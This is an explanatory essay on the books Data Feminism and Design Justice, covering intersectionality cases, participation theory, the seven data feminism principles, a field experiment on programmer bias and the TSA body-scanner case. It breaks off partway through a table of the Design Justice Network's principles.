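# Data Feminism and Design Justice: Two Critiques of AI and Data Systems, and Why Large Organisations Struggle to Apply Them

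## Which ideas do Data Feminism and Design Justice build on?

*Data Feminism* and *Design Justice*, both published by MIT Press in 2020, are books about how data systems and other technologies reproduce social inequality and how people could build them differently. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein wrote *Data Feminism*, which sets out seven principles for data science. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a designer and media scholar then at MIT, wrote *Design Justice*, which draws on ten principles from a network of designers and community organisers. Both books argue that a narrow group of people builds and owns these systems, including AI, while the affected community (everyone who bears a system's effects, whether or not they use it or pay for it) has little say in the decisions. The theory behind this argument is older than either book, and much of it comes from Black feminist writing on American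 law and society.

### Intersectionality

Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine, so they can't be understood separately. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who named the idea, examined three lawsuits in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). Black women had brought them under Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids discrimination at work. Crenshaw criticised single-axis analysis, which considers race or sex without the other.

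In the best known of the three, five Black women challenged the "last hired, first fired" rule at a General Motors car plant in St. Louis. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. GM then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, the company laid off workers who had joined after May 1968, and the workforce fell by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

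The trial judge would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim partly because GM had employed women before the Civil Rights Act, from which he concluded that the seniority rule did not carry forward any earlier sex discrimination. But until 1970 GM kept women off most of the assembly line. Its women production workers made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", and none of them was Black.

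According to the Eighth Circuit, the trial judge thought the race claims were viable, although the usual summary, which Costanza-Chock repeats, is that the court found no race discrimination either, because GM employed Black men. The trial judge wanted to join the claims to another race suit against GM. When the judge in that suit refused, the trial judge dismissed the claims "without prejudice", which left the women free to file again. They had objected to the merger anyway, because theirs was not purely a race claim. The appeal judges did not fully accept the trial judge's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court rulings, they upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, but it is still a very clear example of the blind spot. Because the plant employed both women and Black workers, a check on either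 group alone would have missed what happened to the Black women.

In another case, the Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc., a Div. of Summa Corp* (1983), Tommie Moore said her employer in California kept Black women out of supervisory posts and its best skilled jobs. The courts let her sue only on behalf of Black women. Because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, they doubted that she could represent white women. They also read her testimony to mean that she did not think Black men faced discrimination in the choice of supervisors. Crenshaw points out that the ruling stopped Moore from relying on the figures for all women or for all Black employees, which left her with the small numbers for Black women alone.

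The remaining evidence was weak. Over the period, Black women averaged 4.9 per cent of the workers in Moore's bargaining unit, the group of jobs that her union represented. In June 1979 Hughes had 91 first-level supervisors, so a proportional share would have been four or five Black women, but there were two. If the company had filled those posts by lottery at the 4.9 per cent rate, two or fewer Black women would have been chosen about one time in six, which is far too often for the shortfall to prove discrimination. According to Crenshaw, the court noted that promoting just two more Black women would have produced the expected number, and it declined to find discrimination.

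In June 1979, Black women held none of the 435 skilled posts in the top grades, where 4.9 per cent would have meant about 21. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But the court considered how many Black women were qualified, citing figures that put them at 0.2 per cent of workers in comparable jobs around Los Angeles. At that rate, one would expect fewer than one Black woman in 435 posts, so zero is unremarkable. Moore therefore lost partly because of the small counts and partly because of the court's choice of comparison group. One objection to that choice is that few Black women will have worked in a trade that has long shut them out.

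In the third case, *Payne v. Travenol*, the court found extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant but awarded back pay only to the Black women, reasoning that their interests conflicted with those of Black men. Crenshaw saw that her complaints might look inconsistent, because the judge in the GM case had treated Black women as too similar to white women, while the other courts had treated them as too different from everybody. She answered by comparing Black women to a person standing at an intersection, who can be hit by traffic from one direction or from several at once. This comparison gave intersectionality its name. Black women sometimes face the discrimination white women face, sometimes the discrimination Black men face, and sometimes both together. They also sometimes face discrimination as Black women, which is more than the sum of racial and sex discrimination.

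Courts disagreed even then, and Crenshaw cites a 1980 ruling that Title VII did protect Black women. The federal regulator, the EEOC, later took the same view. Its *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006) states that an employer can break the law by mistreating Black women alone, however fairly it treats white women and Black men. The guidance does not bind courts. Even if a court recognised the claim, a plaintiff in Moore's position would still have a sample of only 91 supervisors.

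### The matrix of domination

Crenshaw showed that forms of disadvantage combine. In her 1990 book *Black Feminist Thought*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described how they operate using a model she called the matrix of domination. She divided the matrix into four domains in the revised edition of 2000. D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) explain these domains in *The Power Chapter* through the history of voting in the United States.

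The structural domain is law and policy, along with the institutions that carry them out. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, referred to "male citizens" when it dealt with voting, and another amendment secured the vote for most women only in 1920. The disciplinary domain is administration, where procedures can shut people out without naming them, as state literacy tests and residency requirements did. D'Ignazio and Klein also include photo-ID rules, purges of the voter rolls and limits on early voting, because the burden falls mostly on people of colour and on people with little money or time. The hegemonic domain is culture and ideas. A 1910s pamphlet addressed to women read, "You do not need a ballot to clean out your sink spout." The interpersonal domain is how an individual experiences the other three. An hourly worker might take time off to vote and find that her name is no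 longer on the roll, or that the queue will cost her half a day's pay.

The voting example shows why the four domains are useful. The 1920 amendment changed the law but left literacy tests in place, so a reformer who looked only at statutes would have thought the problem was solved.

D'Ignazio and Klein go further and say that neither the laws nor the procedures would be possible without the ideas. A pamphlet is not enough to establish this causal claim. It shows that the idea was in circulation, but laws can also influence ideas. For example, a law that bars women from voting shapes people's views of who counts as a citizen. The matrix seems most useful as a guide to where to look. It gives no way to measure the domains against each other or to predict which matters most in a given case.

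Collins also held that almost everyone experiences some mixture of penalty and privilege. A white woman in the American South in 1925 had only just gained the vote, but she rarely faced the literacy test that kept her Black neighbour from voting. D'Ignazio and Klein use "minoritized" for a group of any size that a more powerful group devalues. Women in the United States are minoritized in this sense even though they outnumber men. Costanza-Chock uses the three levels of Collins's 1990 edition (personal, community and institutional) instead of the four domains, but the difference seems to matter little.

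### Situated knowledge and standpoint theory

People's place in the matrix may shape what they know as well as what happens to them. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued this in her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*. She attacked the "god trick", her name for the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. She thought that all knowledge comes from some position, and that researchers who admitted this would be more objective. The philosopher Sandra Harding developed the related standpoint theory. She wanted research to start from the lives of people low in a hierarchy, because their position raises questions that people higher up have no reason to ask. She also wanted researchers to examine their own assumptions as hard as their data, and she called the result "strong objectivity".

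These names cover two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim, which is hard to deny, is that people's position affects what they notice. Costanza-Chock acts on it by telling readers early in the book about being nonbinary, trans, white and on the faculty of a famous university. D'Ignazio and Klein build on it with what they call the privilege hazard, which is that people with good educations and respected credentials are badly placed to recognise oppression because they seldom experience it. In one of their examples, a Google search for "three Black teenagers" still returned mugshots in 2016, while the same search for white teenagers returned wholesome stock photographs. A Black teenager pointed this out. Cases like this show that outsiders can catch faults that a company's own staff miss, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the faults that affected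 people overlooked or that engineers quietly fixed.

There is a decent argument for the stronger claim that disadvantaged positions give *better* knowledge. To get by, people with little power have to learn how the powerful think, whereas the powerful can ignore how everyone else lives. People at the bottom also have less to lose by admitting that a system is unfair.

But disadvantage also cuts people off from information. Moore knew that Hughes had passed her over, but finding out that Black women held none of 435 skilled jobs required counting the whole workforce, which no single employee could do. People in the same position also disagree. The Ninth Circuit said in Moore's case that "mere membership in a sexual or racial group" does not make someone an adequate representative of it. The judges were settling a procedural point, and Crenshaw has good reasons to dislike the result, but the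 difficulty is real and recurs whenever a company invites three people to speak for a community.

People on the receiving end of a system are likely to know more than its builders about how it treats them. That is reason enough to ask them, though it leaves open who should decide. None of these writers goes so far as to claim that the disadvantaged are simply right. Haraway warned against romanticising the view from below, and Collins wrote, in a passage that Costanza-Chock quotes, "No one group has a clear angle of vision."

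### Participatory design and Arnstein's ladder

Costanza-Chock traces co-design, which means designing a system together with its intended users, to Scandinavian efforts in the 1960s and 1970s to involve workers as well as managers in the design of workplace systems. In a well-known early project that began in Norway around 1970, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members wanted to understand the computer systems that employers were introducing. Shop stewards studied the technology, and unions went on to negotiate agreements that gave workers a right to information and some influence when a firm introduced new systems.

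These projects involved workers because they knew things about the job that managers and programmers did not, and because they had a right to a say in changes to their working lives. Strong unions backed that right. A tenant or loan applicant whom an algorithm scores usually has no comparable support, and a company that borrows the Scandinavian methods can hold the workshops without the bargaining. It can also invite a narrower group of people. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, a study of participation in commercial AI labs, note that "the public" in technology design may mean only current or future end users, though more recent writing on AI tends to include everyone a system affects.

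Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programmes, had already published a way to tell a workshop from a bargain. Her ladder of 1969 ranks participation in city planning by how much power the participants get. From bottom to top:

| Rung | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Seats on a powerless committee that lends the plan its approval |
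| Therapy | Sessions that aim to change their attitudes and leave the plan alone |
| Informing | News of the plan, with little chance to answer |
| Consultation | A chance to give views, with no assurance that anyone will act on them |
| Placation | A few advisory seats, while officials keep the final say |
| Partnership | Negotiation, and shared decisions under agreed rules |
| Delegated power | A majority of votes, or a veto, over part of the programme |
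| Citizen control | The running of the programme |

Arnstein called the lowest two rungs of her ladder nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Consultation and partnership are only two rungs apart, but her main dividing line, between tokenism and citizen power, separates them. A project's rung depends on how much power participants have, regardless of how many take part, so a survey with ten thousand respondents ranks below a negotiation with ten people who can refuse.

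Groves and colleagues describe a later five-level scheme that applies the same thinking to data. It starts with informing people, for instance by publishing a model card (a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs). It then moves to consumer surveys, panels of people with relevant experience, and finally boards on which citizens make decisions about datasets. The scheme has no equivalent of Arnstein's two lowest rungs, which describe exercises that only pretend to involve people.

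The ladder measures only how much power participants have, not whether they have the pay, time or enough technical information to use it. A higher rung is not always better, since many hospital patients would rather be seriously consulted about the booking software than have to run it. Arnstein acknowledged that neither citizens nor officials are a uniform group, and Crenshaw's cases show how much differences within a group can matter. A residents' board with full control over a housing algorithm would be on the top rung even if it had only white women and Black men as members, and so no Black women.

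## What does Data Feminism argue?

The team that builds a housing algorithm can be as unrepresentative as the residents' board that oversees it. D’Ignazio and Klein (2020), in *Data Feminism*, start from the people who do the building. They define data science broadly, as any systematic work with information, so a newspaper chart and a machine-learning model both qualify. Their central argument runs roughly like this:

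1. A narrow group of people does most data work and runs the institutions that pay for it.
2. Large data projects are expensive, so they serve the goals of the institutions that can afford them.
3. People seldom notice harms that don't fall on people like themselves.
4. Data systems therefore miss many harms to everyone else, and make some of them worse.

All four are claims of fact. D'Ignazio and Klein add a moral claim, that these inequalities are unjust, and conclude that data workers should try to shift power as well as fix errors.

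Women are underrepresented in computing and AI. In 2018 they held 26 per cent of US computing and mathematical jobs. They made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google, according to the research group AI Now. Women's share of US computer science degrees had fallen from 37 per cent in the mid-1980s to 26 per cent by the time of the book. White men held 82 per cent of the seats on Google's board.

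The institutions that can afford large-scale data are mostly universities, governments and companies, and Data Feminism sums up their goals as science, surveillance and selling. The retailer Target, for instance, used purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion, to predict which customers were pregnant, and sent them coupons. But the United States had no national system for tracking complications in childbirth. D'Ignazio and Klein point out that a company can profit from knowing who is pregnant but not from counting the women who die. Profit can't fully explain this gap, since national systems did track hip replacements and teenage pregnancies.

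The third step rests on the privilege hazard, which the book attributes to ignorance, not malice. A man whom banks have always treated well has little reason to wonder how a credit-scoring system treats other people. D'Ignazio and Klein think the hazard adds up across a field. They write that it would be "a profound surprise" if the elite white men who dominate data science could spot bias in their products before release. This is a very strong prediction, and much of their evidence for it is anecdotal. In the best-known anecdote, a face-detection program failed to detect Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, until she put on a white mask. She later measured the problem by auditing commercial systems with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

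### Seven principles for data work

Under the principle *examine power*, data workers ask who does the work, who benefits from it and whose goals it serves. Maternal deaths are the book's main example. US health officials reported that Black women were over three times as likely as white women to die of causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. A 2016 study found that Black women with college degrees had more severe complications than white women without high school diplomas. But the records were so poor that the investigative news organisation ProPublica asked the public to help identify the dead. By 2019, its reporters had found the names of only 140 of the estimated 700 to 900 women who died in 2016.

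D'Ignazio and Klein treat missing data of this kind as a sign of whose lives an institution values. Institutions can also hold too much data about people. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials used a model to predict child abuse from the records of public services, including drug treatment and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Richer parents paid for private care and left far fewer records. The researcher Virginia Eubanks showed that the model was therefore more likely to find fault with poor parents.

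*Challenge power* means taking action, whether by collecting data, analysing it, imagining alternatives or teaching. Around 1970, people living along a commuter route in Detroit knew that white drivers were killing Black children, but nobody published records of the deaths. Gwendolyn Warren, a local organiser, used political contacts to get the times and places from the police. Black young people from the area then worked with white academic geographers on a map, released in 1971, which showed that six children had been killed at a single corner within six months. Warren also insisted that the geographers teach free courses for college credit, so that residents would have the skills after the project ended.

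The Detroit map is an example of counterdata, which communities or activists collect on matters that official bodies fail to count. A much larger example is María Salguero's map of gender-related killings of women in Mexico, which had more than 5,000 cases from 2016 onwards when the book came out. Salguero found them in press reports and tips from the public, and spent up to four hours a day on this unpaid work. D'Ignazio later designed software with activists to help find such reports. Press coverage is uneven, so some killings may never reach the map. D'Ignazio and Klein also warn that good evidence may change nothing. Officials who don't want to act can always ask for better data. A Mexican government commission had already produced 14 volumes on the killings, yet deaths in Ciudad Juárez went on rising.

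The principle *elevate emotion and embodiment* is that people also learn through feeling and bodily experience, whereas most advice on charts is to keep feeling out of them. The design firm Periscopic drew an arc for each of 11,419 people killed by guns in the United States in 2013. Each arc changes colour at the person's age at death and continues to the age he or she might have reached. The lost years come to 502,025, or about 44 per person. Alberto Cairo, who writes about visualisation, worried that a general audience wouldn't realise that the designers had shaped the data to support a cause. D'Ignazio and Klein answer that every chart persuades, including the plain ones. They are right, but Cairo has a point too. The page gives 93 as the age that a named man killed at 29 could have reached, and a statistical model can support an average over thousands of people much better than a figure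 for one of them.

Under the principle *Rethink binaries and hierarchies*, data workers should ask where a dataset's categories come from and whom they leave out. After the 2018 US elections, the *Guardian* published an interactive map that let readers look for members of Congress like themselves. If a reader chose "trans + nonbinary", the whole map turned grey, because Congress had no such members. Readers would not have seen this if the map had offered only two genders.

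But adding a category can put people at risk. D'Ignazio and Klein call this the paradox of exposure, in which the people who would gain the most from being counted may also face the most danger from it. US officials use the census to draw voting districts and share out billions of dollars, so places with many undocumented immigrants lose influence and money if those residents avoid the census. But the residents may fear deportation if they answer, and a proposal to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census gave them more reason to stay away. Trans people may also both benefit from being counted and be endangered by it. Members of a very small group are easy to identify even in a large, supposedly anonymous dataset. Depending on who is collecting the data and why, D'Ignazio and Klein would accept making the gender question optional, dropping it, or even keeping two categories.

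*Embrace pluralism* means combining several perspectives and giving priority to people with local or first-hand knowledge. Princeton University's Eviction Lab was building a national database of evictions and asked community groups for their records. One of them, the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project in California, wanted to know how the lab would keep the data from landlords. Instead of continuing the conversation, the lab bought lower-quality records from a real-estate data broker. People linked to the Mapping Project later wrote that they and another tenants' group had found three times as many evictions in California as the lab. The lab acknowledges on its website that its California figures are too low. Its director, Matthew Desmond, said that he needed consistent data to compare cities. That is a fair reason, but the lab gave up accuracy for consistency in a state where many tenants needed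 the figures.

*Consider context* means finding out how people produced a dataset before analysing it. In 2014, after the militant group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 schoolgirls in Chibok, the news site FiveThirtyEight reported that Nigeria had seen more than 3,608 kidnappings of young women in 2013 alone. It had to retract the story because it had used GDELT, a database compiled from news reports, and counted many reports of the same event as separate kidnappings. The advice would also have helped D'Ignazio and Klein, who write that Emma DeGraffenreid sued General Motors because it had not hired her, when it had laid her off.

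*Make labor visible* means recognising everyone whose work goes into a data product. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, for example, companies and researchers pay people to do small tasks such as labelling images. The workers earn less than the minimum wage, according to the book, although about half of those in the United States have college degrees. In 2008 the information scholar Lilly Irani and her collaborators built Turkopticon, a tool that let workers report unfair conditions to one another. Its volunteer moderators quit in 2018, saying they were burned out.

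### From data ethics to data justice

Someone could follow much of this advice just to get more accurate results. D’Ignazio and Klein want more than accuracy, and they explain the difference by pairing terms that are common in data ethics with terms that they prefer:

| Terms that leave power where it is | Terms that challenge it |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Justice |
| Bias | Oppression |
| Fairness | Equity |
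| Accountability | Co-liberation |
| Transparency | Reflexivity (examining one's own position) |
| Understanding algorithms | Understanding history, culture and context |

The terms on the left direct attention to a careless programmer or a faulty dataset, and those on the right to laws, institutions and history. Suppose a company's face recognition works badly on dark skin. If the problem is bias, the company should collect more images of dark-skinned faces. The Chinese start-up CloudWalk did this through a deal with the government of Zimbabwe, which was to supply the images in return for a national face database and surveillance equipment. The software may well get better at recognising Black people, but in a country with a dismal human rights record, that could mostly help the police. If the problem is oppression, the company should first ask whether the system ought to exist. D'Ignazio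 and Klein argue that PredPol's software, which told Los Angeles police which neighbourhoods to patrol, should not exist.

Fairness, in the sense of equal treatment, considers only people's present situation, whereas equity also considers how they got there. The book borrows an example from Costanza-Chock, in which MIT chooses its students to make up for decades of exclusion and an entering class might be 90 per cent women and people of colour. To apply this idea, someone has to decide how many decades count, which groups qualify and how much of the burden today's applicants should bear. A developer can check whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, but can't check for equity until someone has settled those questions. The book concedes only that equity is much harder to compute than equality.

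People who want justice still need the methods in the left-hand column. For example, ProPublica audited a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, comparing the scores of about 10,000 people in one Florida county with what they did over the next two years. The tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. This ordinary comparison of error rates prompted a New York City law on the city's own algorithms in 2018. D'Ignazio and Klein accept that such methods are needed, but call the left-hand terms inadequate on their own.

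Co-liberation is the idea that oppressive systems damage everyone, so members of dominant groups also gain from ending them. In a co-liberation project, members of minoritized groups lead the work and manage the money, the community owns the data, and data scientists act as guides. The team judges its success partly by how much trust it built and how much each side learned. The Detroit map came close to this, since the geographers gained local knowledge and the residents gained an education. But as a general claim, the idea that everyone benefits seems too hopeful. Some landlords would lose if tenants had equally good data on them, so a project that aims for shared benefit also needs a plan for the people who expect to lose.

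### Does it matter who writes the code?

An abandoned Amazon recruitment tool shows why the privilege hazard is hard to test. Amazon trained it on past applicants' CVs, mostly from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women". D'Ignazio and Klein attribute this to who works in data science, but those CVs could have skewed the model no matter who wrote the code.

Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tried to separate the two explanations in a field experiment. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to all predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were on a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers. The sample was 71 per cent male, and 52 per cent East Asian, 28 per cent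 white, 15 per cent Indian and about 5 per cent Black or Latino.

The training data came from an international test of adult skills. Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the engineers to one of four conditions:

- training data from a sample with realistic gaps, so that it misrepresented the population
- training data without those gaps
- the flawed data, plus a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
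- the flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample

The researchers also varied the engineers' incentives to do well. Each engineer's program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. Those people had taken the maths test, so the researchers could measure the errors directly. They also gave the programs pairs of profiles that differed only in gender.

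Flawed data caused most of the bias. Better data helped partly by making the engineers work harder, and that extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. VentureBeat ran the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, but the article contradicts it, saying that individuals were more or less equally biased.

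The attempts to change the engineers' behaviour had mixed results. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias. Most didn't follow its advice, however, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

Diversity did help, but in a way the privilege hazard wouldn't lead one to expect. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. If two models' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and doesn't reduce it when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). But averaging can't remove a mistake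 that both models share. If both underrate women by five points, so does their average. The researchers combined finished programs, so the result also doesn't show what happens when men and women discuss a design.

The finding about individuals also has limits. Five per cent of 400 is about 20 Black or Latino engineers, or roughly five in each condition, which is far too few to say much about them. The researchers had also already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success, and the privilege hazard is largely about such choices, including whether anyone thinks to test a camera on dark skin. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that minoritized programmers will write less biased code for a given task, but it doesn't show whether they would choose different tasks or notice different faults.

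One objection is that the book infers too much from workforce demographics. D'Ignazio and Klein partly answer this by calling equal representation "window dressing" unless institutions also change. Their emphasis on how data are produced fits the experiment's main result, but the experiment provides no evidence for their stronger prediction that a privileged team will almost never catch its own mistakes.

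Some later research looks at programmers' attitudes instead of their demographics. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) studied how attitudes to social responsibility and social dominance affect AI programmers' intention to correct bias. Attitudes may be more useful to measure than demographics, but a programmer's intention to fix a model is weaker evidence than the model itself.

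### The 2024 revision for AI

*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024), published four years after the book, puts more weight on who owns AI. It argues that corporations had since achieved a near-total "capture" of AI research, so examining power must now include examining economic power. It blames capitalism directly, arguing that companies set research agendas to maximise profit while other people bear the harms, which include pollution, worse jobs and more surveillance at work.

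Their example is tenant screening, in which landlords buy predictions of who will pay the rent, based on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. The records are of low quality, and racial discrimination in housing has shaped them. Tenants have no comparable way to find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs. Klein and D'Ignazio want developers to build tools that serve tenants. This version of the argument depends much less on the privilege hazard, because even a company with a perfectly diverse staff would have reason to sell screening to landlords, who pay for it.

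Klein and D'Ignazio argue that predictive and generative AI are "status quo machines", mainly for two reasons. Models learn from data about the past, which is full of inequality, and they produce output from the centre of a probability distribution, whereas feminists often learn most from the outliers. The claim fits tenant screening well, because the software can turn one unfair eviction into a reason for the next landlord to refuse the tenant.

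The claim is too simple for language models. These models usually sample from a range of possible words, and developers retrain them after the initial training to change what they tend to write. A chatbot may therefore reflect its developer's choices as much as the average of its training data. Klein and D'Ignazio themselves describe ways to use prediction for change. Following the media theorist Wendy Chun, they suggest treating a biased output like a climate forecast, as a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. They also cite work led by Wonyoung So, which used algorithms to compare ways of closing the wealth gap between Black and white families in the United States.

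The paper also proposes two "potential" principles. One concerns the environment. The paper cites figures showing that Google used 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, 20 per cent more than the year before, and that an average Meta data centre uses as much electricity as 150,000 homes. It treats environmental damage as a feminist issue because the harm falls unequally by gender as well as by region. The figures cover all of the companies' computing, so they don't show how much of the water and power goes to AI.

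The other proposed principle is consent. Klein and D'Ignazio are concerned with both deepfake pornography and the use of people's posts, photographs and artwork to train models without asking them. They start with a definition from Planned Parenthood, the US reproductive health organisation, which says that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Deepfake pornography plainly fails that test, but training data are a harder case. A developer can delete a photograph from a dataset but can't easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it, so requiring consent to be reversible would by itself rule out much current practice. Klein and D'Ignazio also note the feminist criticism that consent focuses too much on the individual, and suggest developing collective forms of it.

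### Geography, politics and architecture

D'Ignazio and Klein admit that the book focuses on the United States, where they write and where they believe racism lies behind the most entrenched inequalities. Salguero's map is an exception, and the 2024 paper draws examples from more places, including speech recognition for the Māori language and workers in Kenya who screened offensive text for ChatGPT. The book's definition of a minoritized group should apply in other countries because it depends on power and not on particular categories, but the categories the book uses may not fit as well. For example, a team in India that copied its usual pairing of race and gender would miss caste.

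A more serious objection is that the book ties its methods to a political programme. D'Ignazio and Klein don't deny this, since they think all systems are political and people who claim to avoid politics usually benefit from the way things are. Even friendly readers have seen this as a drawback. Stella Fritzell, in her review, thought the book closer to a manifesto than a practical guide, though she found firm examples in it. In *Doing the Work*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the maths teacher Elizabeth Garbee praised the book but wondered whom it was for and doubted it would convince any of the sceptics in her life.

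Some of the methods don't depend on the politics. Anyone who analyses GDELT, for example, needs to know whether a row stands for a kidnapping or a news report. Other methods are hard to separate from the politics. D'Ignazio and Klein rework a chart of mental health diagnoses among people jailed for the first time in New York City, which shows a higher rate among white people. They reject the title "Mental Health in Jail" because it hides the finding that matters, and choose "Racism in Jail", with a subtitle saying that white people get more mental health services.

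Data Feminism is right that the chart's bland title hides the point. But the chart shows diagnoses, not services, and diagnosis rates alone can't show why the groups differ. The study attributed the gap partly to discrimination in the jails and partly to differences in diagnosis before people arrived there. The book counts both as structural racism. Readers can't judge that from the chart alone, so a more careful title would report the gap and leave the causes to the text beside it.

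The book also covers data in much more depth than the design of the systems that use them. Allegheny County could have used the same records to offer families help instead of investigating them, and the harm would have been quite different. The book's questions about whose goals a project serves partly cover this. Klein and D'Ignazio go a little further in the 2024 paper, where they concede that pluralism gets harder with large models in terms of "both architecture and access", because only organisations with enormous amounts of data and computing power can train one. As a way forward, they point to a project led by Maria Antoniak, whose team asked pregnant people and healthcare providers what they wanted and feared from a chatbot before building anything. That gives people some influence over what developers make with a language model, but none over how a company trains it.

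## What does Design Justice argue?

*Data Feminism* is mostly about data, whereas Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* is about the systems people have to deal with, from web forms to buildings. It opens in June 2017 at Detroit's main airport. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and whom security officers usually take for a woman, is queuing for the body scanner and already knows it will raise an alarm.

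### The airport body scanner

The scanner uses radio waves to map the surface of the body, and software checks the map for hidden objects. Screening at the time had four steps:

1. An officer looked at the traveller and pressed a blue button for male or a pink one for female.
2. The software compared the scan with the body shape it expected for that sex.
3. If any part of the body differed too much, a yellow patch appeared there on a generic outline of a person.
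4. If the officers decided on a search by hand, the rules called for an officer of the gender that the traveller presented as.

All four steps allow for only two genders. The officer has two buttons, and the software has two models of a normal body. The alarm flags a mismatch with the chosen model as a possible threat. The search rule works only if the traveller is a man or a woman.

To avoid an alarm, a traveller's whole body has to fit one of the models. Costanza-Chock's chest is too large for the male model and the groin doesn't match the female one, so either button leads to an alarm, however considerate the officer is. A third button probably wouldn't help much either, because it would need its own body model and nonbinary people don't share a body shape.

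On this occasion the patch appeared over the groin. A male officer said he would do the search, and Costanza-Chock asked whether he would ask about preferences first. The woman running the scanner stopped him, asked which officer Costanza-Chock preferred, and did the search herself in front of the queue. Costanza-Chock could honestly have answered "neither", but the rules did not allow that answer.

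Costanza-Chock seems to infer how the body models work from the areas that light up. But the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, confirms the main points on its web page *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*. The software relied on "gender-specific inputs", and officers chose the button by judging how the traveller presented. The generic outline was an improvement on earlier scanners, which showed officers an image of the traveller's body that could reveal that someone was trans. The National Center for Transgender Equality's *Traveling While Trans*, written when the software was new, expected it to protect privacy better but raised concerns about the pink and blue buttons.

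One traveller's experience can't show how many people the fault affects. TSA didn't know either, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2022 review by Congress's auditors. Officials at all four airports the auditors visited, and all seven outside organisations they interviewed, thought screening could single out some passengers more often. They mentioned trans people, people with disabilities and people who wear religious headwear. TSA had collected no data on who was sent for extra screening.

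TSA (2022) had by then announced a gender-neutral replacement for the software, which it credited to "close partnership with community stakeholders". It received $18.6 million for the update, according to FedScoop's *TSA testing gender-neutral screening algorithms with airport scanners*. By June 2023 the new algorithm was running at about 340 airports. TSA told GAO that 27 per cent of passengers had a pat-down at about 20 airports where it checked the new software, compared with 52 per cent in the 2022 fiscal year. This compares two months at selected airports with a whole year, so the true improvement may be smaller or larger. The figures also cover all passengers, so they don't show how much the pat-down rate changed for trans people.

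The update was meant to catch more real threats and reduce false alarms, so fairness and security didn't have to conflict here. Costanza-Chock thinks this sort of repair is worth doing but doesn't go far enough. The TSA consulted trans people, then decided with the manufacturer what to build.

### The definition and the ten principles

In Costanza-Chock's working definition, design justice is a way of analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens between groups of people. This includes examining whether a design reinforces or challenges the matrix of domination, which for Costanza-Chock includes capitalism and settler colonialism as well as racism, male dominance and discrimination against disabled people. Designs are judged by their effects, so it doesn't matter whether the scanner's makers thought about trans people. Design justice is also the name of a community of designers who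 want to distribute benefits and burdens more fairly, give the people affected a real say, and recognise design traditions outside the profession.

Someone could accept the analysis without joining the movement. For example, an economist might work out who bears the burden of the scanner's false alarms and still conclude that the security is worth it. The commitments that would rule out this conclusion come mainly from the principles.

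The principles began at a workshop of about thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers at the 2015 Allied Media Conference in Detroit. They wanted to get beyond "design for good", because good intentions hadn't stopped designers from reproducing inequality. The Design Justice Network's *Design Justice Zine Issue 1* describes how groups looked at three Detroit projects that were supposed to bring change: the city plan Detroit Future City, the watchmaker Shinola, and a coat for homeless people. For each project, they drew a Venn diagram of who was involved in the design, who benefited and who was harmed. The overlaps show whether any of the people harmed were involved in the design. If none were, the designers have probably missed something.

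The Design Justice Network, which grew out of the workshop, published the current ten principles in 2018. They fall into roughly four groups (the numbers are the network's own):

| What changes | Principles |
|---|---|
| Who decides | Centre the voices of the people directly affected (2). Treat change as something that emerges from an accountable, accessible and collaborative process, and not as an end point (4). |
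| Who counts as an expert | See the designer as a facilitator (5). Treat everyone as an expert on the basis of their own lived experience (6). Before designing anything new, look for what already works in the community, and respect traditional, Indigenous and local knowledge (10). |
| Who owns the result | Share design knowledge and tools with communities (7). Work towards lasting results that the community leads and controls (8). |
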